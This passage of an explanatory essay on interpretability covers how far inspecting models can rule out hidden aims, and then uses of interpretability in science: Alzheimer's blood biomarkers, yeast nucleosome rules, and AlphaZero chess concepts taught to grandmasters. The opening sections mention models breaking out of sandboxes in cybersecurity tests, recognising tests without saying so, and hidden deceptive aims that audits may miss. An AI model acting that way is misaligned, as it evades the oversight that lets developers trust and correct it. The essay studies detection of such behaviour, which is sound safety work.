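These findings don't show how common such cases are. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, and the activations all came from an early version of the model. The written descriptions may also be wrong, because a tool that produces fluent sentences can add details that aren't in the activations.

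Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant problem with the model's aims. In the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the increase to incidents during cybersecurity tests rather than to anything found by inspecting the model.

Good tests of behaviour have become harder to design since then. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability research, and again rated the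 risk as low. thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What a clean inspection is worth

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a future "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use medical scans, first to diagnose a problem and then to see whether treatment was working. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably in this way by 2027.

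The following month, Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, would not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. Nanda still thought interpretability worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence. According to Nanda, researchers can find evidence for or against a particular suspicion, but proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is extremely hard because they may have missed it. Nanda also thought people were applying a double standard when they rejected tests of behaviour as unreliable but treated interpretability as the only real solution.

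Both would combine inspection with other methods. They differ over how often it could find a hidden aim that is really there, and the value of a clean result depends heavily on this. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden aim before the inspection, and *d* the probability that the inspection would find one. If it never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

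Suppose people start with a 10% suspicion. The first two detection rates below come from AuditBench, for its hardest group of models and its best tool, and the third is a hypothetical "brain scan":

| Chance of finding a hidden aim | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A clean result from the first inspection hardly matters, but one from the third could reasonably change a decision about releasing a model. Even then, the remaining risk of one in 180 may be too high if the possible harm is catastrophic.

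Even the 58% is probably too high for this purpose. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could make ten guesses, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would flag a harmless model. If an inspection flagged 30% of harmless models, the suspicion remaining after a clean result would be 6.3% instead of 4.5%.

Using more checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each find 58% of hidden aims would together miss about 18%, and two clean results would reduce the estimated probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 1.9%. But on AuditBench's hardest group of models, no tool did much better than chatting with the model. Running several similar checks on such a model could give people far more confidence than the evidence supports.

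The Jacobian lens has blind spots. It can only identify concepts that correspond to single words or word fragments, so a plan that no single word describes may not show up clearly. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related. "Blackmail" could appear because the model is considering it or because it has noticed that someone else might. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the representations that the lens reads, so a thoroughly learned bad habit might go undetected. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

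A clean result is more informative when the question is narrow, such as whether a model treated one particular scenario as a test. On 792 positions from audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, a simple score from the lens had an AUC of 0.85 for identifying those where another tool had found that the model recognised a test without saying so. If the score is low throughout a scenario, a tester has some reason to think that the model's good behaviour would carry over to real use. This evidence is limited because the score was judged against another fallible reading of the same model, with no independent record of what the model had recognised.

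## Discovery: from a model's features to hypotheses about the world

An auditor looking for a hidden aim wants to learn about the model. Scientists often read a network to learn about something else, such as a disease or a yeast cell, and the network interests them mainly because it may have picked up a pattern that people missed. The argument for reading it has four steps:

- A large set of data contains a regularity that nobody has noticed.
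- A network trained on the data comes to rely on this regularity, because it helps with the task.
- People can read enough of the network to work out what the regularity is.
- They can then test it without relying on the network.

Because of the last step, a scientist can follow one good lead and ignore the rest of the network, which an auditor can't do. But leads cost money to test. Suppose researchers could measure 2,000 things in the blood, ten of which change with a disease, and a laboratory can afford to test 50. If it chose the 50 at random, it would find an average of 0.25 of those ten. If reading a network helped it choose 50 of which 10% change with the disease, it would find five.

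### What a model encodes, what it uses and what is true

People often run together three claims about a property X:

- **The model encodes X.** Someone can recover X from its activations.
- **The model uses X.** Its answers depend on X.
- **X is a fact about nature.** It holds outside the model and the data the model learned from.

A successful probe supports only the claim that the model encodes X. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to work out what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

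To show that a model uses a feature, researchers can remove or change the feature and see whether the model's answers change as expected. Even then, they may not know what the feature does. For example, suddenly silencing one area of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same area recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupted other parts of the brain, so the experiment did not isolate what that area does.

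Experiments on a model cannot establish that a pattern it has learned is a fact about nature, because the model may have reached its answers in a way unrelated to how the world produced the data. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of precise hypotheses, which people have to test with new data, laboratory experiments or other independent evidence. For example, the pneumonia records did show that asthmatic patients died less often, but asthma does not protect people.

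A hypothesis can also be true even if the model never used it. Someone could misinterpret a network, test the resulting hypothesis and find that it holds in the world. That would still be a discovery, but it would give no reason to expect the next interpretation to lead to another.

### A surprising signal in blood samples

In January 2026, Goodfire reported that it had found a new kind of sign of Alzheimer's disease by examining Pleiades, a neural network with 7 billion weights that belongs to the company Prima Mente. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of signals that the model might have been using. Prima Mente was Goodfire's customer, and the evidence comes from Goodfire's own account.

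When cells die, they release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The neural network Pleiades learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, some of it from blood. Each token stands for either one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a chemical mark that helps control which genes are active. To diagnose Alzheimer's disease, a second network combines what Pleiades computes about a person's fragments into a single answer. The patient data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The independent test group had 25 people from a cohort called OPTIMA.

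Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* begins by examining what the model, Pleiades, encodes. Probes on the last layer accurately recovered a DNA fragment's length and methylation, but were less accurate at recovering its position in the genome. Length is probably easy to recover from any network that reads a sequence token by token, so probes might also have recovered it from an untrained copy of Pleiades. Goodfire doesn't mention making this comparison.

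To find out what the model uses, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the team, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation, not fragment length.

The number nine probably has no special meaning, since dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. A second dictionary for Pleiades might have had six or fifteen features for length, though Hu and colleagues note that the features together can still capture much the same information.

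Goodfire measured the contributions by gradient attribution, which uses the slope of the output with respect to each feature. A common version is:

attribution = activation × slope of the output

The slope describes small changes, so it can be misleading about large ones. In the first version of the two-medicine network, the attribution of H1 for a patient on medicine A alone is only about 0.16, because the output is already close to its maximum, but setting H1 to zero would lower the output by 0.98. A direct test on Pleiades would be to cut every fragment to the same length and see how much worse the diagnosis became. This would also help separate the effect of length from that of methylation, since longer fragments usually have room for more methyl groups.

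Goodfire also found that the activations for different lengths lie along a U-shaped curve, with unusual bends near 147 and 167 letters. These lengths correspond to nucleosomes, which form when DNA in a cell winds around clusters of protein. The core of a nucleosome holds about 147 letters, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next. However, Goodfire describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another, so it is hard to know how meaningful the bends are.

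### How much 25 people can show

Goodfire then tested fragment length directly, without Pleiades. The team calculated seven measures of length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables. They resampled the training group 100 times, kept the 11 variables that passed the selection in at least 90 rounds, and used them in a logistic regression.

They report the results as AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the pneumonia study. Here it comes from pairing each patient with each healthy person, and a pair is in the right order if the patient scores higher:

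AUROC = (patient–healthy pairs in the right order + half of any ties) ÷ (all such pairs)

Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The results for the independent group were:

| What the classifier used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Share of fragments from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
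| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because there were so few people. If 13 of the 25 had the disease, there would be 156 pairs, and each patient would be in 12 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom could then lower the AUROC by 0.08.

Fragment length probably does better than guessing, since its whole interval is above 0.5. Whether it does better than methylation is much less clear. The two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, although that doesn't rule out a real difference. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the interval for the difference of 0.23 would run from about −0.09 to 0.55. Both classifiers ranked the same people, so a direct comparison could be more precise, but Goodfire does not report one.

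The score also can't show that the simple classifier works in the same way as Pleiades. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for the full Pleiades classifier, close to the simple classifier's 0.78. But two classifiers that each got 20 of the 25 people right could disagree about as many as ten of them, a fidelity of only 60%. Goodfire doesn't report how often the simple classifier and Pleiades agreed.

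Even if the result is precise, Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might track something other than Alzheimer's disease. For example, if a clinic left patients' blood standing for longer than other people's, more blood cells could break down in the tube and change the mix of fragments. Goodfire took some precautions. The patients and healthy people in the main study were of similar age and sex, the team used rankings within each person instead of raw lengths, and the test group differed from the main study in age, diagnostic method and possibly the handling of samples. These steps make it less likely that the result comes from how one laboratory worked, but they can't rule out a difference between patients and healthy people that appears in both groups, such as the medicines that patients take.

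Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where the AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. The team took this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to all diseases that damage the brain. But the classifier might also have failed because those samples were collected or processed differently. Including Alzheimer's patients in the same batch would help distinguish between these explanations.

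Goodfire said that tests on larger groups were under way, but no results on fragment length seem to have been reported yet. The biotechnology news outlet GEN describes a Prima Mente study that uses Pleiades to help classify patients at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. If the study succeeds, it would be evidence that the model works, but wouldn't show whether it works because of fragment length.

The idea was also less novel than the word "discovery" implies. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to look for tumours, so somebody might well have tried it on Alzheimer's disease without interpreting a neural network. Goodfire claims only that interpreting the model helped the team choose which of many signals to test first.

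### Finding the enzyme's signature in the data

A second case has much stronger tests. Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at the Stowers Institute wanted to know which DNA sequences determine where nucleosomes sit. Biologists map nucleosomes with an enzyme called MNase, which cuts exposed DNA and mostly spares DNA wrapped in a nucleosome. They then sequence the surviving fragments.

MNase cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others. Chung, Dunkel and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Micrococcal Nuclease Digestion on Nucleosome Positioning Data*, showed that this preference strongly distorts nucleosome maps, and especially models that predict nucleosome positions from DNA sequence. They thought biologists should re-examine whether sequence was a major influence on nucleosome positions in living cells.

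McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, trained a network to predict the ends of these fragments from yeast DNA. Its predictions were accurate on chromosomes left out of its training. But MNase had cut those chromosomes too, so a network could score well partly by learning where the enzyme tends to cut.

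To see what the network had learned, the group used a method they call PISA. Older methods usually give each letter of DNA one attribution for its effect on the whole predicted region. PISA gives it a separate attribution for every position in the prediction:

P(*i* → *j*) = contribution of the letter at position *i* to the prediction at position *j*

If a DNA letter adds 3 to the prediction at one position and subtracts 3 at another, older methods give it a total of zero, while PISA shows both effects. In fruit-fly data, PISA revealed that repeats of the letters CA make the DNA slightly less accessible at the repeat and slightly more accessible on either side, effects that had cancelled out in the usual scores.

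In the yeast data, PISA revealed a strong band of very local effects. The group reasoned that a letter that moves a nucleosome should affect both ends of the fragment, while a letter that only affects the enzyme's cutting should affect just the nearby end. They could therefore separate the two effects by lining up the ends and subtracting. For example, if a letter near the left end contributes 0.5 to the prediction there and 0.2 to the prediction for the right end, then 0.2 of the 0.5 comes from the nucleosome and the remaining 0.3 comes from the enzyme.

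The group used these differences to train one network on the enzyme's preference alone. They then trained a second network to account for whatever the first could not, on the assumption that the two effects multiply:

P(experiment) = P(enzyme) × P(biology)

The original network had learned the enzyme's preference, which improved its predictions. But the preference is a fact about the experiment, not about how yeast arranges its DNA. A list of sequences taken from that network would have mixed those that reflect the enzyme's preference with those that affect how yeast arranges its DNA. After the correction, the list consisted of sequences that biologists could recognise as affecting nucleosomes, including the places where the proteins Abf1 and Reb1 attach to DNA.

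The method depends on nucleosomes having similar effects at both ends, which is not always true. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer worried that the network for the enzyme might capture some real biology. The group retrained that network on regions where fragment lengths varied little and saw no difference.

### Testing the rules in yeast

Many of the sequences were already known, but the network showed where they are and how far their effects reach. An Abf1 or Reb1 site influences the next four or five nucleosomes, often more on one side than the other. The network also identified 12,791 runs of the letter A that help to position nucleosomes. Ordinary searches can't find these without also turning up many runs that do nothing.

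To follow up on the one-sided effects, the group inserted an Abf1 site at every position in a simulated stretch of DNA and recorded which side it affected more. At some positions, the stronger effect switched from the left side to the right, as if something there blocked it. The group repeated this across the genome with four different sequences and found 4,498 such barriers.

The group compared the barriers with results from Micro-C, an experiment that measures which parts of folded DNA touch each other. The network's training data included no Micro-C results, so this was an independent check. Half of the boundaries between folded regions in the Micro-C data lay within 87 letters of a barrier, compared with about 6% if the barriers were scattered at random over yeast's 12 million letters. The match is impressive, though some of it could arise because boundaries and barriers both tend to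 occur near the starts of genes.

A reviewer objected that the finding might be circular. Biologists already knew that Abf1 and Reb1 hold nucleosomes in place, so a network trained on nucleosome data was bound to find barriers where those proteins attach. The group replied that most barriers were not near such sites. Many had several runs of the letter A instead, and nobody knows how these could form a barrier.

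They also used a computer search to find up to three DNA changes that would move a nucleosome away from a particular site, then made the changes in living yeast with CRISPR. The nucleosome moved as predicted. When the reviewer asked how often such designs worked, the group reported on two more, only one of which worked. A press release from the Stowers Institute (2026) says simply that the predictions worked, but two successes in three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

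These edits provide better evidence than another test on held-out data, because the group changed the DNA and observed the result. But the successful design described in detail worked by creating an Abf1 site, and biologists already knew what Abf1 sites do. Testing the new idea would mean removing a cluster of A's from a barrier that has no Abf1 or Reb1 site, then using Micro-C to see whether the boundary disappears.

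Even a successful edit doesn't reveal the mechanism. In fruit flies, changing the site where a protein called Zelda attaches alters the network's prediction for chemical marks on nearby nucleosomes. McAnany and colleagues can't tell from this whether Zelda brings in the enzyme that adds the marks or only opens up the DNA so the enzyme can reach it.

### Features with no known meaning

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on protein models, and many of the features match known biology. According to IBM, a team at MIT found features that correspond to known protein families and functions, and these features were easier to interpret than the model's neurons. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from another protein model, each described by AI agents. According to these descriptions, 2,984 of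 the features correspond to places where other molecules bind and 1,189 to the parts of enzymes that drive chemical reactions.

When a feature matches existing knowledge, the match is a useful check on how the feature was interpreted, but it is not a discovery. Any new findings should be among the features that don't match. In *RumiFold* (2026), 13.7% of the features in one dictionary matched a known annotation, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The 86% that didn't match could include unknown biology, combinations of familiar properties, and accidents of how the autoencoder divided up the activations.

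Probes can't search among these features, because a researcher has to choose a property before training a probe. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are attractive in biology mainly because they don't require this choice, even though they tend to do worse than probes at detecting chosen properties. The project uses a language model to describe each feature, then turns the description into a testable prediction. For a feature with no known meaning, the decisive test would be in a laboratory, where biologists could change the parts of a protein where the feature is active and measure whether the protein still does its job.

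### Whether prediction is enough for science

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and its database now has structures for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists use these structures every day without a readable theory of how proteins fold. Perhaps science needs only models that predict well, and the wish to understand them is left over from when people had to do the calculations themselves.

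King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, replies that a predictive model does not choose its own question, propose explanations or design a decisive experiment. This is true, but it mainly shows that science involves more than prediction. People could do those other jobs themselves without examining what the model has learned.

The first yeast network predicted the results of an MNase experiment, including the effects of the enzyme. That was useful for forecasting another MNase experiment, but it was an error for anyone who wanted to learn about yeast, and a higher score on the same kind of data would not have revealed it. The group could correct the error because they had examined what the network had learned.

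Zeitlinger told the Stowers Institute that prediction "usually isn't the goal" with the laboratory's DNA models, because the biologists already have the experimental data. They want to know what the network had to learn to reproduce that data.

People also need to understand a result to recognise it as a discovery. Gambhir and colleagues argue that physicists have to be able to check a claimed discovery and compare it with what they already know, or they can't tell whether it is new. The same researchers accept black boxes for other purposes. If a simulation based on known physics takes weeks to run, a network that gives the same answers in seconds is useful even if nobody can follow its calculations, as long as physicists know when they can rely on it.

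A readable hypothesis also helps people choose the next experiment. King describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam's software stored competing hypotheses in logical form, so it could select experiments for which they predicted different results. Someone who knows only that a network predicts Alzheimer's disease from blood would find it hard to choose the next experiment. The hypothesis that patients have shorter fragments from certain cells suggests several experiments, including one that varies how long the blood stands before processing.

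The yeast edits partly support the other side. The computer search that designed them needed only the network's predictions, and the group explained the designs afterwards. Once a network predicts the right thing, people can sometimes use it to change a cell without first understanding why the change works.

Diagnosis may not require much understanding either. WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer's disease* (2026) describes a test that measures proteins in the blood and detects Alzheimer's plaques with over 90% accuracy. If a test based on Pleiades proved more accurate in large trials, doctors could reasonably use it before anyone knew what it was detecting. Researchers looking for a treatment would still need to know whether the short fragments came from dying brain cells, the immune system or the way a clinic stored its samples.

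## Discovery: teaching people what a machine has learned

Researchers could test fragment length easily, because they already had a name for it and a way to measure it. A network might also learn something that people have no name for and can't use until somebody learns it from the network. Chess is a good place to find out whether this can happen, because players have been writing down what they know for centuries, programs have been stronger than people for more than two decades, and anyone can check a move with a strong program.

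Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. They describe human knowledge, H, and machine knowledge, M, as overlapping sets:

- M ∩ H is what both know.
- H − M is what only people know.
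- M − H is what only machines know.

Most research on interpreting neural networks looks for knowledge that the machine and people share (M ∩ H), because it starts from concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge that the machine has and people lack (M − H), but that people could learn.

### Finding an idea by comparing lines of play

AlphaZero combines a network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. After each search there is a record of the line of play it preferred and the lines it rejected. The group assumed that the preferred line serves some idea, and that the idea corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find the direction **v**, they solved this problem:

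minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**ₜ⁻ is the list at the same point in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, which gives a score for how strongly the idea is present. The L1 norm, ‖**v**‖₁, is the sum of the numbers in **v** with minus signs dropped. Making it small favours directions that use few units. A list of zeros would satisfy the conditions as printed, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the two scores.

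Suppose there are only two units and the gap must be at least 1. The first unit's activation is 2 higher in the preferred line at each of two steps. The second unit's activation is 1 higher at the first step and 1 lower at the second. The directions (0.5, 0) and (1, 1) both meet the conditions, but their norms are 0.5 and 2, so the method chooses the first, which ignores the inconsistent unit.

Many directions would fit a single pair of lines, so the group compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points. They reversed the inequality to find ideas about what to avoid and skipped pairs that the search had rated about equally.

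They also concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. Their disagreements probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training, which was less likely to be elementary.

### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

Many of the directions were useless for teaching because they described familiar ideas or fitted only one position. The group first checked whether another network could learn each concept. They used the concept's prototypes, which are positions where its direction separates the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested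 it on others.

The student improved more on the concept after training on prototypes than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. But training on prototypes also improved its choices in random positions, and did so more than training on random positions. The student may therefore have improved because the prototypes are good training positions in general, rather than because they teach a particular concept.

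For the novelty filter, the group tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in two sets of activations, one from human games and one from AlphaZero's:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The error is the squared distance between the concept and the closest mixture of *k* directions. If the human directions leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty is 0.1. The group kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every *k* they tried.

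The choice of student removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Together, they would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Even these may not be new to people, because the filter compares games rather than knowledge. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's own games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage.

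### The test on four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the place of the student network. Each first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice.

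| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would fit seven correct answers out of 16 rather than 15.

In one of the puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring out a piece. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it with a pawn by playing h7 to h6. This produces the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

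A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost otherwise. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but a queen sacrifice normally brings an immediate gain, and here White just goes on developing pieces.

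In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. Yet the player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called the idea in the second puzzle useful but "not natural."

### How much the scores can show

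Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The group reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But given these counts and the total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be below about 0.32 if the concepts are independent. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be unusual by chance. Counting only whether scores rose or fell gives weaker evidence, because if both were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time.

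Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. The players had just seen a series of AlphaZero's surprising moves, so they may have started to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already look for such moves routinely. A second group of grandmasters could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions before taking the same final test. The researchers had used this comparison for the student network.

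Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than results against opponents. Each player was taught different concepts, so we can't tell whether those who improved more were better students or had easier concepts. In the abstract on their Oxford group's website, Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and a proof of concept, which seems right. It is reasonable evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but weak evidence about what they learned.

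Michie's ultra-strong criterion would also require a comparison with players who spent the same time on AlphaZero's games but never saw the selected puzzles. People can learn a lot that way. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that human Go players had improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs. The case for looking inside the network depends on whether doing so teaches people faster than studying its games, or teaches them things they would otherwise miss.

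The grandmasters' praise for the ideas as "clever" and "very interesting" is poor evidence that they learned them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to three groups of online workers. One group received only recommended moves. A second also received empty explanations, such as that a move was the most advantageous, and a third was told what the move did, such as attacking a king and rook at once. The researchers report that even poor explanations make people more satisfied. A larger study of AlphaZero's concepts could use a similar design, with test scores as the main result.

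Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster test since Schut and colleagues posted their preprint in October 2023. Later work has mostly extended the search for concepts. For example, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also compares better and worse lines of play, but uses a sparse autoencoder to find many features at once.

### New ideas in familiar words

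Michalski's postulate requires descriptions like those an expert might produce, whereas the aim of discovery is to find ideas that no expert has had. If "like" refers to content, the novelty filter directly contradicts the postulate by discarding the concepts that human games express best.

The conflict is smaller if the postulate covers only the form of a description. "Lure the pawn to h6 before retreating the bishop, because the queen sacrifice works only with the pawn there" uses words that every player knows, yet it describes an idea that a world champion missed. But it covers only one position. Schut and colleagues try to describe the whole concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, which would fit much of ordinary chess. The player learned something from the examples that this description probably could not teach.

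Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Chess players already use words this way. A beginner learns what a "fork" is from a few examples, and afterwards needs only the word. For discovery, whether experts can learn to use a description matters more than whether they would have written it.

Insisting on familiar terms from the start makes it easier to find what people already know. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to propose yes-or-no properties of chess positions as short programs. Without looking inside a chess network, they kept the properties that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Eight models produced 192 properties. Being ahead in material, which beginners learn to count, was true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones.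 Among the properties from the four leading models, the one that overlapped least with those from the other models compared pins and similar threats. It was only 1.16 percentage points more common in winning positions than in losing ones.

These descriptions have the advantage that people can read and check them. Fifteen titled players preferred explanations built from them to the same models' direct explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, which would mean no preference. The descriptions cover what tends to separate good positions from bad ones, which may not be what any chess program computes.

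### Whether some knowledge is too large to learn

The AlphaZero method can find only ideas that correspond to a single direction using few units, and people never saw most of the candidates. A strong network may also contain knowledge that no person could learn in any form.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of this in an 18-layer network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching. They tested how well they could read six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its activations. A version of Schut and colleagues' method reached about 80% to 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50% to 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

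Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. The results fit that conclusion, but they could also arise because layers near the output have to settle on a move, and the network may discard information about the centre once it has used it. Failing to find six old concepts in a layer also doesn't show that the layer contains new ones. Comparing layers within one network can't show that stronger play requires concepts that are less human. Researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger networks to show that.

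The accuracy also depends on the probe. On ordinary chess, a more flexible probe that saw the activations for the whole position scored only 57% to 67%, while the simpler method scored 77% to 86%. The activations evidently contained the information, but the flexible probe failed to learn it from the 1,500 or so positions available. Low scores in deep layers could partly have the same cause.

Other chess networks seem to have learned more familiar concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human concepts from AlphaZero, although it had never seen a human game. They also looked for patterns without choosing a concept in advance, and Press and Golubev point out that most of those found in the later layers remain unexplained. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) read 172 concepts from the network Maia-2 with about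 96% accuracy after both of its main processing blocks. But Maia-2 learned to imitate human players, and two blocks are too few to show what happens deep inside a network trained to win.

Experiments with Maia-2 also suggest that strong play may depend more on using familiar concepts well than on having new ones. Users can set Maia-2 to imitate players of different strengths. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where it blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones, and they could read the concepts from the model almost equally well at every setting. When they retrained only the output layer on such positions, the share of best moves at the lowest setting rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the model already had the information it needed for good moves. Schut and colleagues similarly suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in how it matches ideas to positions. If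 so, a grandmaster may mostly need to learn when a familiar idea applies.

That could still be too much to learn if the answer depends on long calculation. The line with the queen sacrifice continues for ten half-moves after the bishop goes to g5. A player who considered three options at each half-move would face 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lines. A good concept helps the player choose which few to examine, but some positions may have no such shortcut. Barthelemy concludes in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) that chess programs often recommend sequences that most players, especially non-experts, can't handle.

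It is hard to show that people can't learn an idea, because when they fail to learn it, the teaching may have been poor. The grandmasters had limited time, no explanations in words and no chance to ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. A player who found out this way why the natural bishop move fails might have learned some of the concepts on which scores stayed the same or fell.

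## Explanation: giving true reasons for a single decision

A grandmaster who wants to know why AlphaZero rejects one natural bishop move doesn't need to understand everything AlphaZero has learned about chess. Similarly, a patient may ask about one diagnosis, or a loan applicant about one refusal. People can often explain a single decision without describing the whole model, but the explanation has to be true of the model and also answer the question the person asked, which a true explanation doesn't always do.

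### A rule that covers one case

Craven took this idea from Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University, who built expert systems out of neural networks in the 1980s. An expert system is a program that gives specialised advice, usually by applying rules that experts have written. Getting those rules from experts was slow and expensive, so Gallant trained a network on examples and used its weights in place of the rules. His program, MACIE, could still justify a conclusion with an if-then rule. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) found this amusing because the network contained no such rules.

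The trick is to work out which facts are enough to settle the case. One of Gallant's examples has three inputs, V1 to V3, which are +1 if true, −1 if false and left out of the sum if unknown. The network chooses the conclusion with the highest total:

- G1 = −1 + 2·V1 + 2·V2 + 5·V3
- G2 = −2 + 2·V1 − V2 − 5·V3
- G3 = 1 + 3·V1 + 3·V2 − 4·V3

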